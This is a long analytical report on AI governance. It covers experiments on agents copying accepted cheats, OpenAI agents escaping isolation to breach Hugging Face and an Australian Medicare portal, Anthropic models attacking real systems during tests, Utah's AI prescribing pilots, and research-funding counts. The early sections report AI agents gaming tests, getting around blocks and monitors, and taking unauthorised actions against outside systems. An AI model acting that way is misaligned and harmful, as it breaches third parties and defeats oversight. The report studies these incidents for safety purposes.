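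In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Agents could also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

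Catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the team's records cheated too. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection reduces copying but leaves it far above the rate of cheating among agents working alone. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to pass. If so, managers should probably remove rejected cheats from shared records instead of just labelling them.

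Warnings worked better when they came early. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after another warning. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This may help explain why the group chat in the sepsis experiment achieved so little, since a chat is useful only if somebody posts the right warning in time.

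Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the next problem, but in a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem.

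The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently elsewhere, since Vaid cites researchers who found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating spreads but not how often it starts in real teams.

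### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Agents at OpenAI had already shared ways to cheat, without any researcher planting the first one. According to OpenAI's technical report, this began in May 2026, when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents in training impossible tasks, which depended on files they could not reach. The agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal service for distributing software, and the notes grew into a message board.

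OpenAI missed several chances to stop what followed:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. They shut it down and added restrictions, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how important the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

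The next day agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtained credentials and private code. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the following day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems. It told the public a day later.

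The agents' isolation failed, but OpenAI's failure to act on warnings was worse. Its staff had noticed the agents' behaviour seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Better detection would have been of limited use, because the existing monitoring worked and OpenAI still did not stop the tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and pause work automatically if nobody resolves them. That should help with mistakes like the one on 27 June, as long as staff do not wrongly mark a serious problem as resolved.

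METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they wrote down most often was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The case resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents could not pass honestly but could see others passing dishonestly.

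The investigation was narrow. According to its opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their agreement with the company excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI could redact the report and that the investigators could not test the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, although one of those models had taken part in the attack. These objections are fair, but they matter less for what the agents did, which the transcripts record, than for how OpenAI managed them, for which the public still has only the company's account.

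### The Australian Medicare portal

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June, an Australian government website blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

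OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August while searching for misbehaviour by its models, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. It attributed the delay to checking the facts. The limits on the agent, the company's monitoring and its reporting had therefore all failed, and Australia learned of the break-in 12 weeks after it happened.

The government's defences failed too. Its systems had not detected the breach, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. Services Australia, which runs the portal, then took five days to report the breach to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Rules that require companies to report incidents will do less good if the organisations receiving the reports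 are slow to act on them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open. In six runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

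In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. Isolation failed in every case. Monitoring also failed, since nobody noticed the open connection for up to seven months. But keeping agents off the internet would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

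Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the first three cases were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, and it was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that when it restarted this model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack. The company now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task and were too willing to risk harm. The run in which the model stopped was therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, and outside investigators would need access to the models as well as the transcripts to discover this.

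Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. It has since built a simulation of the Claude Mythos 5 case, in which that model takes a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do so about 30% of the time. That is progress, but such a failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent with access to other people's computers.

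The table compares how long each case took to come to light.

| Case | What failed | Break-in | Company found it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation; acting on alerts | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Limits on the agent; monitoring; reporting | 18 June | August | 23 September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Isolation; monitoring | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
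| Anthropic, fourth case | Isolation; monitoring | January | August | September |

### How common these failures are

Nobody can calculate a useful failure rate from these cases, because there is no agreed count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Anthropic comes closest to supplying one. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth case, the company searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes seven break-ins in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The two rates cover almost the same events, but they differ so much because the larger total includes many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. Neither rate measures the chance that an agent in an office will break into someone else's computer.

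Counting agents is no better, because the 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were sharing information, so their behaviour is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Companies also find only the incidents they search for, and there is little public data on deployed systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

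AI may be less dangerous in everyday use than the incidents suggest. Developers run cybersecurity tests without some of the usual safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely unless someone has told a model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case weakens that argument, because OpenAI's agent had only been asked to look up some statistics.

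### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah is trying to give AI freedom in stages, whereas AI companies had given their agents too much and discovered the consequences later. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The state waived its rule that only a licensed clinician may prescribe. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it may not treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne.

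HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) sets out the stages:

| Patients | How physicians check the AI |
|---|---|
| First 100 | They review each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400, up to the 500th | They review each prescription afterwards, every week |
| After the 500th | They check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, along with how often the reviewing physicians agree with the AI. This is a sensible design for a low-risk treatment. In the first stage, a physician can catch problems before the patient gets the medicine, and the state does not have to wait months for a company to search its records.

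There are too few patients to rule out rare harms. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true risk could still be about 3%, because at that risk there is roughly a 5% chance that all 100 would be unharmed. After 500 patients without a serious reaction, the risk could still be about 0.6% by the same reasoning. That may be good enough for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

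As HealthDay describes them, the stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, not on how well it has done. Two other companies in Utah's programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This rule is better because it lets regulators look at the results first.

The first results come from an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations, according to a summary on the Human Progress website. It referred the other cases to a human, and physicians considered 31% of those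 referrals overcautious.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because it counts every renewal that at least one of the two physicians approved. If each physician had independently approved 83% of the renewals, the figure would be the same. The physicians' judgments probably overlapped more than independent ones would, in which case each approved more than 83%, but the state should publish how often both approved.

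Critics have raised objections that agreement rates do not address. Utah's medical licensing board complained that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot and warned that it put patients at risk. The state then removed two drugs from the list and, for the acne pilot, let the board choose a physician to oversee the reviews. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable if a prescribing error injures a patient. Staged oversight can limit how many patients an error affects, but someone still has to compensate those it harms.

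## How much research goes into managing AI, and why there are gaps

People who doubt that anyone knows how to manage AI often add that hardly anyone is studying it. Several groups have checked by counting papers, policy documents and staff. Their estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 0.3% to about 12%, mainly because the groups counted different things in different years.

### What the counts of papers measure

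The best-known estimate is that about 2% of AI research is about safety. It comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which searches a database of about 260 million scholarly articles. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's first count, about 30,000 safety papers between 2017 and 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The yearly number of safety papers more than quadrupled over that period, but their share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research also grew.

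ETO tries to include everything that people commonly link to AI safety or security. It trained a machine-learning model to find such articles and warns that the model makes mistakes. ETO leaves out unpublished work and articles that appeared only in Chinese.

A newer count covers only the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers were about safety, or 0.3%. In 2026, 999 of 11,979 were, or 8.3%, not including that year's NeurIPS. This count defines safety much more narrowly than ETO's does. It includes work on the dangers of frontier AI and on models that pursue the wrong goals, but puts fairness, truthfulness and reliability in other categories.

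Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found the highest share. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. They searched these for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, or 12%. (Elsewhere in the paper the totals add up to only 8,261, which would make the share 14%.)

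These counts mostly miss law, business and the social sciences. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, searched Web of Science, an index of journals in all subjects, in October 2024. More than 220,000 studies mentioned AI, and about 6,000 of those also mentioned governance or regulation. Many of the 6,000 are probably irrelevant, since biologists and engineers also use the word "regulation". When Kim and colleagues narrowed the search to the kinds of AI that the EU's AI Act restricts, they discarded 490 of 1,048 results as irrelevant and, after removing duplicates, had 510 studies.

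| Count | Years | Papers on safety or governance | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 (broad definition) | All AI research in English | About 2% |
| Leading conferences | 2019 | 9 (narrow definition) | 2,701 accepted papers | 0.3% |
| Leading conferences | 2026 | 999 (narrow definition) | 11,979 accepted papers | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 (broad definition) | 9,439 generative AI papers from 11 institutions | 12% |
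| Kim and colleagues | To October 2024 | About 6,000 (unchecked keyword search) | Over 220,000 studies that mention AI | Just under 3% |

Suppose a university team shows that a hiring program built on a language model favours men. Strauss and colleagues would count this as safety research, and ETO probably would too, but it would fall under fairness in the conference count. A paper on using AI to spot crop disease would lower the share of safety papers in ETO's count, but would usually fall outside Strauss and colleagues' sample, which contains only work on generative AI. ETO gets a low share, despite its broad definition of safety research, because it compares safety papers with a large and varied field.

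Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Of the 22,661 conference papers from 2019 to 2023, only 215, or about 1%, were on safety. ETO's published figure of 2% also stops at 2023, before most of the field's growth.

ETO has since extended its data, and its *AI safety* page now covers 2019 to 2024. The page's figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles, 21% of them with an American author. That share was 30% in the previous edition, although five of the six years are the same. American research cannot have shrunk that much in one year. The more likely cause is a change in the records of where authors work, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions. Small differences between countries or editions therefore deserve little weight.

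We can't judge from these shares whether there is enough safety research. If the number of AI papers on crop disease doubled, safety's share of AI research would fall, but nobody would need more safety research. The subjects researchers choose are more informative than the total.

### Research on AI in real use

Researchers can study an AI system before its release (pre-deployment research) or in real use (post-deployment research). The distinction matters because a model can pass its tests and still do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

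Most safety research at the leading conferences is about the models themselves. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are on explaining what happens inside a model (interpretability) and 457 are on training models to behave as intended. Only 53 are on monitoring, 45 on the safety of groups of agents, and 26 on policy and governance.

Strauss and colleagues find a similar pattern, and their most quoted result is that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones deal with high-stakes matters of deployment. It is easy to read these as shares of safety research, but they are shares of all generative AI papers. The companies published 67 such papers out of 1,527, and the universities 217 out of 3,578. (These totals are smaller than the earlier ones because a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.)

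The table gives the papers they found on each topic, and how many of those count as safety research.

| Topic | Corporate papers | Academic papers | Share that is safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 85% |
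| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Applying the last column to the others gives about 114 safety papers on these topics, or about one in six of all the safety papers in the sample after the same adjustment for authorship. The estimate is rough, partly because one paper can appear under two topics, but it suggests the gap is smaller than it would be if 4% were the share of safety research.

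The searches behind the table were also crude. Strauss and colleagues looked for medical papers with the words "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they would have missed one that mentioned only doctors and patients. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which sometimes discuss persuasion. The searches could also overcount, since a paper could count under finance just for testing whether a model can interpret company accounts. These flaws are less likely to explain the small numbers on companionship and addiction. None of the papers on behaviour covered people who become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, though tens of millions of people now use companion apps.

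### What American officials write about

Officials' attention to AI risks is uneven too. For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed laws and agency guidance. They used a language model to record which of 14 sectors and 24 risks each document covered, and in how much detail. They then compared this coverage with ratings from 272 experts, who had scored each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a scale of 1 to 5.

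The gap for each risk and sector is the experts' vulnerability rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, minus the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If every expert gave finance a 5 for fraud, its vulnerability would be 1. 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap would be 0.8.

Finance and health care had the largest gaps. The typical expert considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mentioned it, 36 of them in detail. Health care appeared in 170 documents, compared with 392 for public administration. Only nine documents discussed the risks of AI agents interacting with one another, and only one did so in detail. Experiments have since shown that agents that behave well alone can fail as a team.

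The collection leaves out the many general laws that banks and hospitals already have to obey, because those laws are not specifically about AI, so the gaps don't measure how well the law protects people. Yet it includes a provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service, because that provision mentions AI as a possible subject. Hung and colleagues say that the gaps show where to look further and do not prove a lack of regulation. A useful next step would be to check whether existing banking law covers a particular harm, such as AI-assisted fraud against bank customers.

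### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese listed the organisations in the field and judged the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications.

The technical figure is probably too low. It includes 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, and readers questioned the DeepMind and Anthropic numbers as surprisingly small. It also omits people who work on safety only part of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised past years' figures upwards, which suggested that the current figure might also miss a third to a half of the people it should include. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations.

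The non-technical figure is a poor measure of how many people study the management of AI. Only about a third of the staff on that list work at organisations labelled "research". The others include campaigners at Pause AI and 50 people at the European AI Office, who apply the law rather than study its effects. The list also omits most law schools and business schools.

None of these counts gives total spending. For illustration, if each of the 1,100 people cost $300,000 a year, the whole field would cost $330 million a year. Bengio and colleagues say that developing one leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that revenues from frontier models have grown by more than 400% in a year, and asks governments and companies to invest enough for safety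 research to keep up.

Much of the charitable money comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Among the conference papers on safety, 120 thank it and 10 thank the next most common charitable funder. Open Philanthropy has also given more than $100 million to the Georgetown centre that houses ETO. It therefore funds both safety research and the best-known measure of how little there is, though ETO's broad definition makes the field look larger rather than smaller.

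### Commercial incentives

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps mainly on commercial incentives. A company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for the people suing it. They cite lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and note that Meta afterwards loosened its limits on sexual role-play. They also observe that companies concentrate on criminals in their reports on misuse and say little about harm from ordinary, profitable use.

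Safety makes up 16% of corporate papers and 12% of academic ones, so incentives don't simply discourage companies from doing safety research. They may instead lead companies to study the faults their customers would notice. Consistent with this, papers on accuracy make up 1.6% of corporate research and 0.8% of academic research, while papers on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, make up 0.5% and 1.5%. These percentages come from a few dozen papers, so they are suggestive at best.

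Commercial incentives cannot explain the whole gap, because universities have no chatbot business to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered these topics. Secrecy also seems to explain only part of the sharp fall in Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI from 2023 to 2024. Journalists have reported that the company was holding work back from competitors, but Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024.

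Strauss and colleagues also blame an "x-risk ideology", meaning a preoccupation with rare catastrophes at the expense of present harms. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction would call that a sensible priority. The explanation also fits badly with how little research they found on the safety of AI agents, a subject that ought to especially interest people who worry about AI escaping control.

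### Company data and disclosure

Companies have data on how people use their products that outsiders mostly lack. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 490,000 people a week, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Nobody outside the company could have produced this figure or can check it. The figure also doesn't show whether chatbots make users' mental health worse, since people who are already unwell may use them more. To find that out, researchers would have to follow users over time.

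Outside researchers rely on incidents reported in the press and a few collections of published chats. Anthropic has a tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, but Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers only conversations in the company's own app. It omits products that other businesses build with Anthropic's models, and those products may lack the app's safeguards.

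Still, researchers can study many aspects of AI in use without a company's permission. They can recruit their own participants, as METR did to measure programmers' speed. In another experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. So lack of data explains why nobody knows how common many harms are, but it doesn't explain why so few people have run experiments like these.

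Strauss and colleagues propose that AI companies release records of how their systems behave, with users' private details obscured, in return for some legal protection. This resembles the rules for American banks, which must report transactions that look criminal and are protected by law from being sued over honest reports. Academics would get limited samples of the AI records, and approved auditors would see more. The records would help most with rare harms, which a researcher with a few hundred volunteers may never observe.

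Companies are also disclosing less about how they build their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without their training code. In 2020, they released about as many with training code as without it. Several of the largest developers no longer disclose the size of their models, how much data they used or how long training took. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on their openness, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

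Safety research has grown even as companies disclosed less. The leading conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. This secrecy may have changed what researchers can study, since outsiders cannot repeat a company's training or check its account of what went wrong. But researchers would learn little from training code about whether a chatbot harms lonely teenagers. For questions about deployment, records of how people use AI matter more.

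### Speed and academic rewards

Some researchers say that AI changes too fast to study. During a two-year trial of a chatbot in schools, the company would probably replace the model several times. The main reviews also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues' report came out in February 2026 but covers evidence only up to December 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Lawmakers are slower still. Some provisions that Hung and colleagues studied took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days.

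If the speed of AI development were the main obstacle to research, we would expect good evidence on matters that change slowly, such as whether staff report an AI's errors and whether companies keep their promises. These depend on people and organisations, so findings about them should remain useful when a new model arrives. Yet Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on these either. Rapid change is a good reason to distrust old measurements of what a model can do, but it does little to justify not studying how a hospital supervises one.

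Another explanation is that universities reward technical novelty. A computer scientist may advance faster by developing a new training method than by carefully checking whether an old safeguard works. The conference figures, 657 papers on interpretability and 26 on policy, are weak evidence for this because the conferences are technical and law professors are unlikely to submit papers to them.

Citation counts, however, give an ambitious academic some reason to choose safety. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers, most of them perhaps technical, may account for much of the safety average. A proper test would compare the careers of researchers who develop new methods with those of researchers who evaluate existing ones. None of the counts does this, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

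### Measuring whether a rule worked

The last explanation is that researchers have few agreed ways to tell whether a rule has worked. According to the United Nations University, documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. That increase could happen even if rules were working. AI use may have grown by more than 55%, in which case there were fewer incidents per use. A new law requiring companies to report incidents would also raise the count, even if it made AI safer.

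Measuring a model's behaviour is also difficult. Stanford HAI reports that nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy or explainability. Improving one quality can also make another worse. Stronger privacy, for example, can make a system less fair, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two. Almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on ability tests, but Stanford HAI found that few publish scores on tests of responsible behaviour.

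Companies' own safety rules have the same weakness. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they will handle the risks of more capable models. A typical one promises that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add security and monitoring before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues explain that these documents, unlike the rules for nuclear power and aviation, rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Without one, outsiders have no standard for judging whether the company made the right decision. They also have no established procedure for checking the decision before release.

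This explanation has the best support, because it applies to both companies and universities, and to both slow and fast questions. More money or data would not fully solve the problem, because even a researcher with complete access to OpenAI's records would still have to decide what counts as a failure and estimate how many failures there would have been without the rule.

### Whether management is still neglected

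Some people reply that the neglect is over, and for technical safety they have a good case. Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences grew about 25-fold in seven years. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in AI safety. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers that could be checked did, so most of the new work came from outside that specialist group.

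A similar argument is that the percentages are low but the total is large. Semafor's reporter asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T went on sale. Thirty thousand papers on the safety of a young technology is a lot by that standard. Companies can also argue that they do much of their safety work while building products and never publish it.

The usual counts of research on managing AI also look too low once work in law, business, medicine and education is included. Kim and colleagues found 186 studies on AI in education and training alone, and 64 on the management of workers. But a large literature does not necessarily contain evidence about what works. The EU's AI Act had entered into force only a few months before their search, so hardly any of the 510 studies could have measured its effects. Most could only discuss what such a law ought to do or what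 problems it might face.

### What researchers know about particular measures

The number of papers on a question doesn't always show how much researchers know about it, because one well-designed trial can settle a question that hundreds of papers have only discussed. Researchers know a good deal about some ways to manage AI and very little about others. The table draws on Bengio and colleagues' review.

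| Measure | What researchers have found | What they still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | It can stop a model from learning a broad subject, such as how to make biological weapons | Whether it works as well for narrow kinds of bad behaviour |
| Training models to resist misuse | It blocks many known tricks, but one project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models | How often real criminals succeed |
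| Hiring people to attack a model before release | They find faults that standard tests miss, but the results depend on who they are and how long they try | Whether finding nothing means that the risk is low |
| Having a person check the AI's decisions | People trust the AI too much, especially when checking takes effort | How to keep checkers alert in a real workplace |
| Companies' voluntary promises | Companies have kept earlier ones unevenly | Whether keeping them reduces harm |
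| Laws on reporting and transparency | Several places now have them | Almost everything about their effects, because they are so new |

The evidence is strongest for changes to the model itself, which researchers can test repeatedly in a laboratory, and it gets weaker as more people and organisations are involved. This supports the claim that nobody yet understands some parts of managing AI. It does not show that those parts can't be understood, because few people have tried to study them in the field.

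Laws about frontier AI will be the hardest to evaluate. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they usually sell the same model in many countries, so a law that binds them all leaves no similar company for comparison. Rules for organisations that use AI are easier to evaluate. A state could make half its hospitals record and review their AI systems' mistakes, and extend the rule to the other half a year later. Independent doctors would have to count the mistakes in both groups, since hospitals under the new rule would record more mistakes even if their AI systems made the same number.

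## Past bans on other technologies

No country has banned the development of frontier AI, so evidence about whether a ban would work has to come from other technologies. Some people think a ban would be futile. The company Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, argues that AI agents able to replace human workers are inevitable. Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, quotes this argument and rejects it. If Mechanize were right about useful technologies in general, people would rarely have given up one that they could have built and profited from.

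Each apparent case of restraint raises the questions of whether people really held back and whether doing so was worth the value lost. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts published three case studies of technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue but avoided or delayed because of possible harm to others. The table gives the estimates of lost value in the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

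| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | Large countries and international bodies | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Human challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for Covid-19 alone |

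### Geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the climate damage the spraying might prevent. A large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, which might still be worthwhile, but no country has tried.

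Researchers at first avoided writing about solar geoengineering, and until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers have attempted two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed such work, funders followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Without experiments, governments cannot tell how large the risks are, so they do not use the technology.

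A taboo among scientists does not stop people who don't need their approval. In April 2022 the startup Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but nobody had stopped the company.

It is unclear whether the restraint was worthwhile. AI Impacts considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of global warming, but it also attributes the lack of action to there being too little research to know that the risks are small. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions the benefits as well, arguing that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies. The trillions in the table may therefore be far too high, and opponents blocked the experiments that would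 help settle the matter.

### Nuclear power

Countries with similar technology have made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

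The United States never banned nuclear power, but it built almost no reactors for decades. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the companion study on nuclear power, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Strict licensing can therefore have nearly the same effect as a ban, even if nobody intends it.

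To estimate the loss, AI Impacts supposes that the United States had cheaper nuclear plants and used them for another 20% of its electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year. If they replaced coal at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes 0.03, so the switch would also save about 20,000 lives a year. Replacing gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year and little money.

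The figure for coal is out of date for American plants. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people a year in the early 2000s, but only 1,600 in 2020. That is roughly 20 deaths per terawatt-hour in the earlier period and two in 2020. Giving up nuclear power probably did cause many thousands of American deaths a year for decades, but far fewer by 2020.

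### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany offers a better measurement because it shut down working reactors on known dates. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused one confirmed death from radiation. In response, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

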